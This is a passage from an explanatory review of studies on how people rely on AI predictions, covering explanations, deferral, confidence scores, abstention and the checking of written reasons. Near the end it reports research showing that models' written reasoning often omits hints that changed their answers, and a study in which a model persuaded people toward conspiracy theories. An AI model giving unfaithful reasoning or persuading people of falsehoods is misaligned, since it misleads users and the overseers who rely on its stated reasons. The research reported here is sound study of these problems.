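We can't compare these AUROC values with those of confidence scores in earlier sections, because the researchers deliberately included as many images with misleading confidence as with helpful confidence. This made the displayed confidence of little use overall.

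On everyday images, showing people similar images helped them accept right labels and reject wrong ones. In one case the network had labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, and the similar images showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the photographed bird lacked. On dog images, the similar images made people accept more labels, both right and wrong. They often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, which looks like confirmation to someone who doesn't know the breeds.

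The results change when right and wrong labels appear in realistic proportions. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen reweighted the results to match the original datasets and compared people with an automatic confidence threshold. The threshold made the right accept-or-reject decision for about 81% of images in both datasets. On everyday images, people who saw only the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and heatmaps raised this by up to four percentage points. The heatmaps of conspicuous objects were among those that helped, so the gain is weak evidence that people learned anything about the classifier.

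On dogs, people who saw only the confidence or a heatmap were less accurate than the threshold, while those who saw similar images reached 82.9% accuracy, even though they accepted many of the network's errors. They gained by rejecting fewer correct labels, which does not help someone worried about accepted errors. The network labels 71% of the dog photographs correctly and with high confidence. People accepted 97% of these labels when they saw similar images and 87% when they saw only the confidence, which adds 7.7 percentage points to their overall accuracy.

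Eleven machine-learning researchers also took the test. The five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right in 68% of cases, and the six who saw similar images were right in 77%, but both groups were very small.

In *HIVE* (2021), Kim, Meister and colleagues removed the class names so that participants had to judge a prediction from its explanation alone. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. Besides Grad-CAM, they tested BagNet, which adds up evidence from small image regions, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which compare parts of the image with stored patches from training images.

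| Explanation | Images | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM | everyday objects | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet | everyday objects | 66.0% | 64.4% |

In every study, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence as support for what one already believes. The studies had no group without explanations, because participants were not shown class names and would have had nothing else to judge. The results therefore show that these explanations are a poor way to tell right predictions from wrong ones, but not that they caused participants to trust the predictions.

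In another task, participants saw the explanations for four possible classes side by side and had to pick the correct class. With Grad-CAM explanations of bird images, they picked it 71% of the time when the network's prediction was right but only 26% when it was wrong, about the rate expected from guessing. Participants still liked having explanations. For low-risk uses, they would prefer a model without explanations only if it was, on average, 6.2% more accurate, and for high-risk uses, 10.9% more accurate.

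*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE treats the patch-based networks unfairly. HIVE hides the strength of each match, splits the patches by class, and asks for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which vary widely from person to person. The results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree may therefore partly reflect how the study presented these networks.

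Pointing out what the images have in common can help. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built two classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, that compare a new image with training images patch by patch. Their explanations show up to five training images, with boxes that link five pairs of matching patches, such as two beaks. The study had 709 users. These are the results for birds, with two of the values calculated from the published totals:

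| Classifier and explanation | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 89.9% | 41.2% | 0.66 |
| Nearest neighbours, similar images | 96.3% | 33.2% | 0.65 |
| EMD-Corr, similar images with boxes | 84.9% | 50.3% | 0.68 |
| CHM-Corr, similar images with boxes | 86.0% | 53.5% | 0.70 |

Each group worked with a different classifier and different images, so some of these differences may not be due to the explanations. Two further groups allow a cleaner comparison because they saw the same images and neighbours with the boxes hidden. Accuracy was 4.0 points higher with the boxes for CHM-Corr and 3.5 points higher for EMD-Corr. The researchers suggest that boxes on background or other uninformative patches gave people a reason to doubt the label.

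The boxes made no significant difference on everyday objects, which most people can recognise without help. People without any explanation did best, at 81.6%.

Professional training does not remove the problem. In a randomised study of 457 US clinicians, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues showed participants predictions from deliberately biased AI models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. When clinicians also saw heatmaps, which should have revealed that the model relied on irrelevant parts of the X-ray, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

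### Examples with and without their labels

Two studies of similar examples reached opposite conclusions, and a difference in what they displayed may explain why.

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, showed 274 participants 12 bird photographs. Participants first named the species themselves, using reference images, then saw the AI's suggestion, which was right for seven of the 12 photographs, and could change their answer. Their first answers show whether the advice changed their minds, since a person who gives the AI's wrong answer might have given it anyway.

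| Explanation | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Own error corrected when the AI was right | Own right answer kept when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Highlighted features (SHAP) | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Two similar images | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

Advice improved accuracy in all four groups, and explanations did not add to the benefit. Similar images made people more willing to switch to the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The last two columns are averages over individuals who varied widely (standard deviations of 24 to 37 percentage points), so small differences between groups mean little.

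Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that showing people similar examples improved their decisions. The 26 participants guessed either whether a person earned more than $50,000 or which profession a short biography described, and thought aloud while working with the AI. The AI was right in 62.5% of cases, and participants working alone were right in about 60%. With highlighted features, participants were right in 61% of income cases and 64% of profession cases. With two similar examples, they were right in 71% of cases on both tasks. Compared with working alone, participants did better with highlighted features when the AI was right, but worse when it was wrong. With examples, they also did better when the AI was right, and did no worse when it was wrong.

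The examples in this study came with their true labels and the AI's predictions, so a participant could see that the AI had misjudged two very similar people. Casolin and colleagues left these labels out because they wanted the examples to contain no more information than the highlighted features.

The labels made a large difference to how often participants corrected the AI. In the published counts, participants working with examples faced 78 wrong AI predictions. In 23 of these cases, the AI had also been wrong about both examples, and participants reached the right answer in 20. They reached it in only 14 of the other 55. The AI was never wrong about both examples when its prediction was right, so a simple automatic rule could have rejected those 23 predictions without rejecting any correct ones. However, the tasks contained only a handful of distinct cases, and most participants had machine-learning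 experience.

Highlighted features sometimes led people to abandon correct answers. When participants had been right on their own and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 13 of 31 cases with highlighted features and in 24 of 38 with examples. One participant complained that coloured highlights in the text made them think less.

### Why people accept wrong predictions

One account of overreliance is that people may take the presence of an explanation as a sign of the system's competence, whatever the explanation contains. This fits the dog-breed results, where similar images raised the acceptance rate from 67% to 73%. It fits the everyday images less well, since the rate stayed between 62% and 64% whatever people saw. The content of an explanation clearly also matters, because heatmaps of conspicuous objects made people accept fewer dog labels, and boxes around matching patches made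 them reject more bird labels.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide, not necessarily consciously, whether checking is worth the effort. They can solve the task themselves, check the AI's answer, or just accept it. If reading an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, the explanation gives people no new reason to check. The researchers point out that most earlier studies used tasks like this, such as comprehension questions where reading the AI's reasons for its answer takes about as long as reading the passage.

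They tested this in five experiments with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people who saw an explanation accepted wrong answers as often as those who saw only the answer. In harder mazes, they accepted fewer than the answer-only group. Overreliance also fell when the explanations were easier to follow and when a right answer paid more. The effects of difficulty and pay suggest that people don't trust explanations automatically.

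Effort is only part of the explanation. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study talked through the explanations in front of a researcher and still accepted more wrong predictions when features were highlighted. Some had no opinion about the occupation in question and deferred to the AI. Similarly, a lay person who studies two nearly identical dog breeds for ten minutes may still be unable to tell them apart. Measures that force people to think can also make them more sceptical in general. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures, such as delaying the explanation, reduced acceptance of both wrong and right predictions.

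Fok and Weld argued in 2023 that explanations help only when they make it easier to verify the answer. A path drawn through a maze helps because anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. A heatmap on a dog's head doesn't help verify the breed, because it would probably highlight the head whichever breed the network predicted. Their account also explains why similar images helped with lorikeets but not with dogs, since such images allow verification only if the viewer can see the relevant difference.

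This account fits more of the results than the other two, but it doesn't explain two findings. If it were the whole explanation, an explanation that doesn't help people check an answer should make no difference, yet several made people worse at rejecting errors than no explanation did. People may have been persuaded by the mere presence of an explanation, which could account for that harm. The labelled examples also helped, although they didn't prove any answer right or wrong. They showed that the AI had failed on similar cases, which is evidence about its reliability that even someone who can't judge bird species could use.

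### When the model gives no answer

Withholding a model's doubtful predictions should prevent people from accepting them. Researchers usually test this idea by simulation. They collect the decisions that people and a model made separately on the same cases, then replace the model's doubtful answers with the people's. This assumes that people who learn that the model has abstained decide exactly as they would without it.

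Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians' task was to treat patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them or none. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. The AI scored each condition from 0 to 100.

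Each clinician saw nine cases, drawn from 45 based on real patients. The first three came without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to two groups. The first group saw all of the AI's predictions. The second saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions the researchers had marked as harmful. Three of the six cases contained at least one such prediction. Before continuing, clinicians in the second group had to confirm that a deferral did not mean that the AI considered the condition absent.

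The table covers only decisions about conditions for which the AI's prediction was marked as harmful.

| | No AI | Harmful predictions shown | Harmful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding those predictions restored five of the 12 points. This gain came entirely from fewer unneeded treatments. Clinicians missed needed treatments as often when the AI abstained as when it gave wrong predictions, and significantly more often than when they worked without AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that missing a needed treatment may be the more harmful mistake for these patients.

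The researchers suggest that clinicians treated less after an abstention because some still read it as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the check. Alternatively, the conditions with a visible score may have come to mind more easily and seemed more likely causes. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI withheld a prediction, at 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without AI. The study did not test leaving out predictions without a message, so it could not show whether the message itself caused the change.

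Experience with such tools may reduce missed treatments after abstentions. Clinicians who had never used one in practice missed needed treatments more often after an abstention than without AI, by 13 percentage points. For those who had used one, the difference was 2 points. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test differences between groups reliably.

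Some of the main comparisons are also uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy when predictions were withheld runs from 40% to 69%. This accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy without AI, and the researchers did not report a test of the difference between showing and withholding predictions. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected comparisons with them, but this problem does not apply to the comparison between the two groups with AI.

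The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which of the AI's 135 predictions to withhold. They chose 28, on which the AI was right only about 10% of the time. This let them study the clinicians' reaction separately from the quality of the reject option, but no real reject option is that good at finding errors. An ordinary confidence threshold would also withhold many helpful predictions, so a hospital using one could recover less accuracy than this study did.

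An earlier experiment gave a more favourable result. Jabbour and colleagues report that Bondi and colleagues found in 2022 that deferral reduced the harm from AI errors in a wildlife conservation task. Participants saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, so no visible predictions could distract them from a missing one.

A simulation would have used the clinicians' accuracy without AI, 62%, for the cases where the model withheld its prediction. Their actual accuracy on those cases was 55%, so the simulation would have underestimated the cost of rejection used in Chow's rule.

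### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold sends people the cases that are hard for the model, but some of these are even harder for people. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen calculated what would happen if the AI decided the images it was confident about and users judged its labels for the rest. On everyday objects, the share of correct decisions rose from 85.8% to 87.9%, averaged over four classifiers. On birds, it stayed at 86.8%, because lay people were no better than the AI at the cases they received.

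Learning to defer takes the person's skill into account. Let $\eta_k(x)$ be the true probability that class $k$ is right for input $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the person would answer correctly. If all errors cost the same and the person's time is free, the system should defer when

$$q(x) > \max_k \eta_k(x).$$

Suppose one X-ray is badly blurred and another shows a fracture that is obvious to a radiologist but unusual in the training data:

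| | Model right | Radiologist right | Threshold of 0.85 | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred image | 75% | 60% | radiologist decides | model decides |
| Unusual fracture | 92% | 98% | model decides | radiologist decides |

With 100 images of each kind, the threshold gives 152 correct answers and learning to defer gives 173. If the radiologist's time has a cost, we subtract that cost from $q(x)$ before comparing.

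Nobody knows $q(x)$ directly, but a network can learn it from past cases for which both the true label $y$ and the person's answer $m$ are on record. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag proposed giving the classifier one extra output, "defer", and training it with the loss

$$-\ln p_y - \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\ln p_{\text{defer}}.$$

The first term rewards the network for giving the true class a high probability. The second applies only when the person was right, and rewards it for deferring. For a given input, the expected loss is $-\sum_k \eta_k \ln p_k - q \ln p_{\text{defer}}$. The outputs have to sum to one, so the loss is smallest when they are proportional to their weights:

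$$p_k = \frac{\eta_k}{1+q}, \qquad p_{\text{defer}} = \frac{q}{1+q}.$$

"Defer" is therefore the largest output exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the model's most probable class. For the blurred X-ray, the outputs would be 0.47 and 0.16 for the two classes and 0.38 for "defer", so the model would classify the image itself.

This needs records of what people decided, which many datasets lack. A system trained on one radiologist's answers may also defer the wrong cases to a colleague with different strengths, and it may defer more cases than the staff can handle unless the designer limits the number. If the recorded answers come from clinicians working without AI, $q(x)$ describes how well they decide alone, but they may do worse when told that the system has deferred.

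### Referring mammograms to radiologists

Breast screening is well suited to deferral because almost all mammograms are normal. Only about six in 1,000 women screened have cancer, yet many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram.

In 2022, Leibig and colleagues tested decision referral on past examinations from the German screening programme. In this scheme, the software classifies the mammograms it is confident about as normal or suspicious and refers the rest to a radiologist. The software alone was less accurate than a radiologist. Together, they detected 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than a radiologist alone and correctly classified 1.0 percentage points more of the healthy women, with the software deciding 63% of the examinations. The study simulated referral using the radiologists' original decisions, so it assumed that they would decide the same way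 if the software had referred the case to them. Jabbour and colleagues later tested this assumption.

A more cautious version has since gone into routine use. Eisemann and colleagues reported in 2025 on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites in Germany. The software tags mammograms that it rates as clearly normal. If a radiologist sees nothing suspicious in a mammogram that the software rates as highly suspicious, it prompts the radiologist to look again. It shows no assessment for the remaining mammograms. Two radiologists still read every examination, so no decision depends on the software alone.

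With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. They called back slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women could have differed in ways the statistical adjustments missed.

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to two groups. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the examinations with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. This reduced readings by 44%, and the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group. They also saw the risk scores and the software's marks on suspicious areas, so the trial does not show how much of the increase in detection came from using the scores to assign one or two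 readers.

In screening, the absence of an assessment can be informative. Suppose software tags 60% of mammograms as normal and misses no cancers. If six in 1,000 women have cancer, all six are among the 400 untagged mammograms, a rate of 15 per 1,000. A radiologist who knows this should be more suspicious of an untagged mammogram than of one read without software. The clinicians in the respiratory study had no such reason to change their judgement when the AI abstained, because the deferral message did not indicate whether the condition was likely.

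## Stated confidence and written reasons in language models

The screening software returns a risk score or a tag. A language model returns text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a vision-language model does the same for questions about an image. Either can act as a classifier when asked to choose between options. It can also state its confidence, decline to answer, and write out its reasons. A reject option could use any of these outputs, but the same model generates both them and the answer.

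### Three kinds of confidence score

Suppose a doctor asks a model what is causing a patient's breathlessness. The model gives a probability of 0.40 to the answer "pneumonia", 0.35 to "heart failure" and 0.25 to "cardiac failure", another name for heart failure.

| Score | How to get it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens | 0.40 for "pneumonia" |
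| Agreement | Ask many times with random sampling, group the answers by meaning, take the share of the largest group | about 0.60 for heart failure |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model to write a number | whatever it writes, perhaps "95%" |

The most likely single answer is pneumonia, but the model gives more total probability to heart failure, which it calls by two names. Semantic entropy, a variant of agreement, groups answers with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. Here it is 0.67, compared with 1.08 if we treat the three wordings as separate answers.

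In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) argue that the probability of a piece of text is not the probability of the decision it expresses. They trained two versions of a medical model, one that writes its answer and one that returns a probability for every listed option. On three of four kinds of task, the second version was about as accurate as the first, and its probabilities matched its observed accuracy far better. The first version did better at counting cells. The second version also learned from more labels per image, so the output format may not explain the whole difference.

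Users can see a model's stated confidence on the screen after a single run, whereas token probabilities require access to the model's internals and measuring agreement requires several runs.

### Stated confidence as a gate for brain scans

*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a threshold on stated confidence can decide which brain scans to refer to a clinician. For each of 3,888 single MRI slices, eight vision-language models with freely available weights answered whether it showed a tumour or gross abnormality and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. 1,206 slices came from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 70% of those slices contained an annotated lesion or treatment-related change. The other 2,682 came from 100 healthy volunteers, so every "yes" on those slices counted as an error.

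No threshold selected a set of answers with an error rate of 5% or less on the patients' slices, for any of the eight models. The researchers searched for thresholds using the correct labels, which favours the models, so this is a strong negative result. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Lesions found | Average stated confidence | Coverage at 10% error | Coverage at 20% error | Coverage at 20% error, ignoring confidence |
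|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 92–94% | 24.4% | 48.3% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69% | 95–96% | 0% | 57.8% | 0% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 64% | 80–81% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 42% | 95% | 0% | 0% | 35.2% |

The rule in the last column accepts every "yes" answer if at most 20% of them are wrong. For Gemma and MedGemma, it covers more slices than any confidence threshold. MedGemma's "yes" answers were right 84% of the time and its "no" answers only 38%, but it seems to state "no" with more confidence, so a threshold is more likely to accept the less accurate "no" answers.

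The relation between confidence and correctness also reversed between the two populations, for all eight models. To explain this, the researchers split the covariance between confidence and correctness, which is positive when right answers tend to have higher confidence. Let $q$ be the share of "yes" answers, $\mu$ the average confidence of each answer and $a$ its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{Cov} = q(1-q)\,(\mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}})\,(a_{\text{yes}} - a_{\text{no}}) + \text{differences within each answer}$$

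Gemma's confidence averaged about 97% for "yes" answers and about 90% for "no" answers, whether or not they were right. Among the patients, its "yes" answers were right 83% of the time and its "no" answers 44%, so the first term is positive, at about 0.006. Among healthy volunteers, "no" is always the right answer, so the term becomes −0.016. If a threshold accepted every "yes" and rejected every "no", the accepted answers would be wrong on 17% of the patients' slices and all of the volunteers'.

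The share of slices with lesions matters even within one group of patients. If 10% of the patients' slices had lesions instead of 70%, 81% of Gemma's "yes" answers would be wrong. A hospital therefore can't reuse a tumour clinic's threshold for general screening. Validating the threshold on healthy people would be no safer, because InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% target on the volunteers without rejecting anything but missed 58% of the slices with lesions.

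Some of the errors may be debatable, because the labels came from annotations of several types of scan and the models saw only one. But when the researchers restricted the test to large lesions and to negative slices far from any annotation, the four models they checked still had zero coverage at 5% error. They did not test token probabilities or agreement on these images.

Training can make stated confidence more reliable, at least on questions like those used in training. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, fine-tuned MedGemma-4B to state a confidence that matched how often it answered correctly over ten attempts. In some training examples, they used a black image in place of the real one to teach the model to lower its confidence when it had no visual evidence. Error AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 on questions from the dataset used in training and from 0.53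 to 0.64 on a second dataset. On the hardest dataset, where the model was right less than a quarter of the time, it stayed near chance at 0.51.

### Do models decline the questions they would get wrong?

A model can also apply its own reject option by declining to answer. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions based on research papers about the Arctic. Each question had an option to abstain. A second version replaced the correct answer with another wrong one, so abstaining was the only right choice. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows the models' accuracy on the questions they chose to answer when the correct answer was available.

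| Model | Abstained, correct answer available | Abstained, correct answer removed | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | about 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | about 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | about 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | about 59% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | about 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | about 58% |

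Astra seems to have abstained on the right questions, because it was very accurate on those it answered. But abstaining also left it with far fewer correct answers, about 34 of every 100 questions, compared with about 57 for Sol, which answered almost everything. Sonnet 5 declined half of the questions but was no more accurate on the rest than models that declined hardly any.

No model abstained much more often when the correct answer was removed. The average increase across all eight was only five percentage points, and Astra still chose a wrong option for about a quarter of the questions. Software wrote and checked the questions without review by Arctic scientists, so some of the answers marked as wrong may be right.

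Two other benchmarks suggest that abstention partly reflects a general tendency to decline. In *PhantomBench* (2026), models that abstained more often on invented concepts also did so more often on real ones. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-Mini declined to answer about half of the questions. A comparison of two small models in the same benchmark is more encouraging. Both gave the same share of acceptable answers, 38.8%, but Llama-3.1-8B abstained more often and made errors on 30% of questions, while Gemma-2-9B made errors on 59%.

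The best models have improved on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis. Correct answers add to the score, wrong answers subtract from it and refusals do neither, so a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores zero. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above zero when the test came out, and the best scored 13. On a later version of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43.

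Much of this improvement may come from answering more questions correctly. Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, so a score of 43 means that it got roughly 24% wrong and declined about 9%. Artificial Analysis has since revised the test, and Claude Fable 5.2 now answers 79% correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions a model either gets wrong or declines. A model can also get a low rate by declining nearly every question, which may be why a model with only a billion parameters once led this ranking.

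Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to predict, before answering, whether they could solve a question. Reinforcement learning rewarded a model when its prediction matched its record over five earlier attempts. The main measure, macro F1, averages how well a model identifies the questions it can solve and those it can't, and 1 is perfect. Training raised the macro F1 of the small model Qwen3-4B on maths questions from 0.51 to 0.80, and the model solved as many problems as before. Scores that can be computed only after the model has answered in full did nearly as well without this training, at 0.76 for the lowest token probability, 0.78 for agreement among five answers and 0.75 for semantic entropy.

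Fine-tuning the same model directly on the labels "solve" and "delegate" removed almost all of its ability to do maths. On science questions, reinforcement learning raised macro F1 only from 0.42 to 0.64. A maths question counted as solvable if one of five attempts succeeded, so a model could correctly predict that it can solve a question it usually gets wrong.

A model can also abstain partway through its reasoning. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to use the model's internal state after every token to estimate how likely the final answer is to be right. The system abstains as soon as this estimate falls below the value of abstaining, which is Chow's rule applied at every step. Without abstention, Qwen2.5 answered 43% of olympiad maths problems correctly. When it answered only 10% of the problems, 91% of its answers were right, compared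 with 75% for the best alternative method.

### Checking written reasons against a source

A heatmap shows where a network found its evidence, but someone still has to judge whether the evidence is good. A written reason often makes claims that software can compare with a text. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) tested written explanations from GPT-3 and related models. They called an explanation factual if it agreed with the source text, and consistent if the answer followed from it.

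One of their tasks used short artificial texts that name people's jobs and friends, followed by questions such as "Who hangs out with a student?" A correct explanation combines two sentences from the text, so a program can check it by exact matching. InstructGPT's explanations were factual only about half of the time, but in 90% of cases either the explanation was factual and the answer right, or neither was. Checking the explanation therefore helped predict whether the answer was right. When the researchers went through the model's five most likely answers and took the first with a factual explanation, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%.

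Ordinary text rarely allows exact matches. For questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, Ye and Durrett measured the share of words in each sentence of the explanation that also appeared in the best-matching paragraph, and used the lowest share as the score. Combining this score with the model's probability raised the accuracy of accepted answers, averaged over all coverages, from 64.4% to 68.8%. The explanation therefore added information that the confidence lacked, unlike the chest X-ray heatmaps in the earlier section. A likely reason is that this check compares the explanation with something outside the model.

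Checking a model's stated facts against a source does not detect faulty logic. Asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older, InstructGPT gave birth years that matched the source, 1835 for Atzerodt and 1808 for Johnson, but then wrongly answered "Atzerodt".

More recent systems use separate models to check the evidence. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes one that splits a scientific claim or question into conditions and marks some of them as critical. For each condition, a language-inference model finds the sentence that most strongly supports it and the one that most strongly contradicts it. The system accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every critical condition, and abstains if its confidence is too low. Across six language models, abstention substantially reduced errors at moderate coverage, while accuracy without abstention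 differed little between models.

The confidence formula uses only the critical condition with the largest difference between support and contradiction, so confidence can be high even when another critical condition has little support. Suppose the question is whether a drug lowers blood pressure in children. The evidence strongly supports that the drug lowers blood pressure (0.95 for, 0.02 against) but hardly mentions children (0.10 for, 0.05 against). The system's looser rule for questions requires only one supported condition and no contradicted ones, so it would answer "yes" with a confidence of 0.93.

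Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, applied an evidence check to a text classifier that sorts medical notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories. Their system accepts a category only if the classifier is confident, the symptoms in the note support the category, and a check for language problems finds none. On 5,000 notes, 71.5% of the classifier's predictions were correct. The system accepted 72.3% of the predictions, and 84.4% of those were correct. It rejected about 860 errors and 525 correct predictions. These results combine all three checks, so they don't show how much the evidence check contributed.

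### Reasons that leave out the cause

Written reasons can be factual and consistent and still be unfaithful. In one of Ye and Durrett's experimental set-ups, for example, the model wrote its answer before its explanation, so the explanation couldn't influence the answer. Yet on the artificial texts, the answer followed from 95% of these explanations, compared with 65% when InstructGPT wrote the explanation first.

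In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and measured how often models' written reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. A reject option that searched the reasoning for improper influences would have missed most of these cases. Newer models may mention hints more or less often, so anyone using such a check would have to repeat the test on their own model.

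### What written reasons do to readers

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Some saw an explanation by ChatGPT, which gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. Others saw passages from Wikipedia, or arguments by ChatGPT for both sides. In the last column, a judgement that matches ChatGPT's verdict counts as accepting it, as in the previous section.

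| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 0.55 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.67 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.61 |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% | 0.65 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.65 |

Overall accuracy was almost the same with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and people took one minute per claim with explanations instead of two and a half. But people were less accurate with wrong explanations than with no help. Those who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because they noticed that it contradicted itself, so wrong explanations from a more fluent model might be harder to detect.

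Longer explanations can increase trust without helping people find errors. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Using only the explanations, people separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78. In a second experiment, participants saw long explanations for some questions and only the answer with a phrase such as "I am not sure" for others. The long explanations made people more confident in the answers, but the AUROC of their estimates was 0.54, compared with 0.57 for the short phrase.

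In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), seeing a model's answer and stated confidence raised 1,364 participants' accuracy from 62% to 70%, but their own confidence from 69% to 85%. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model that argued for or against it. Both kinds of argument changed beliefs substantially, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy reported more trust in AI afterwards. A later correction reversed the effect on their beliefs.

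As a remedy, Steyvers and colleagues kept only responses whose wording matched the model's token probability, with "I am not sure" for low values and "I am sure" for high ones. People's estimates then separated right answers from wrong ones better, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most people did not know enough to replace an answer they doubted.
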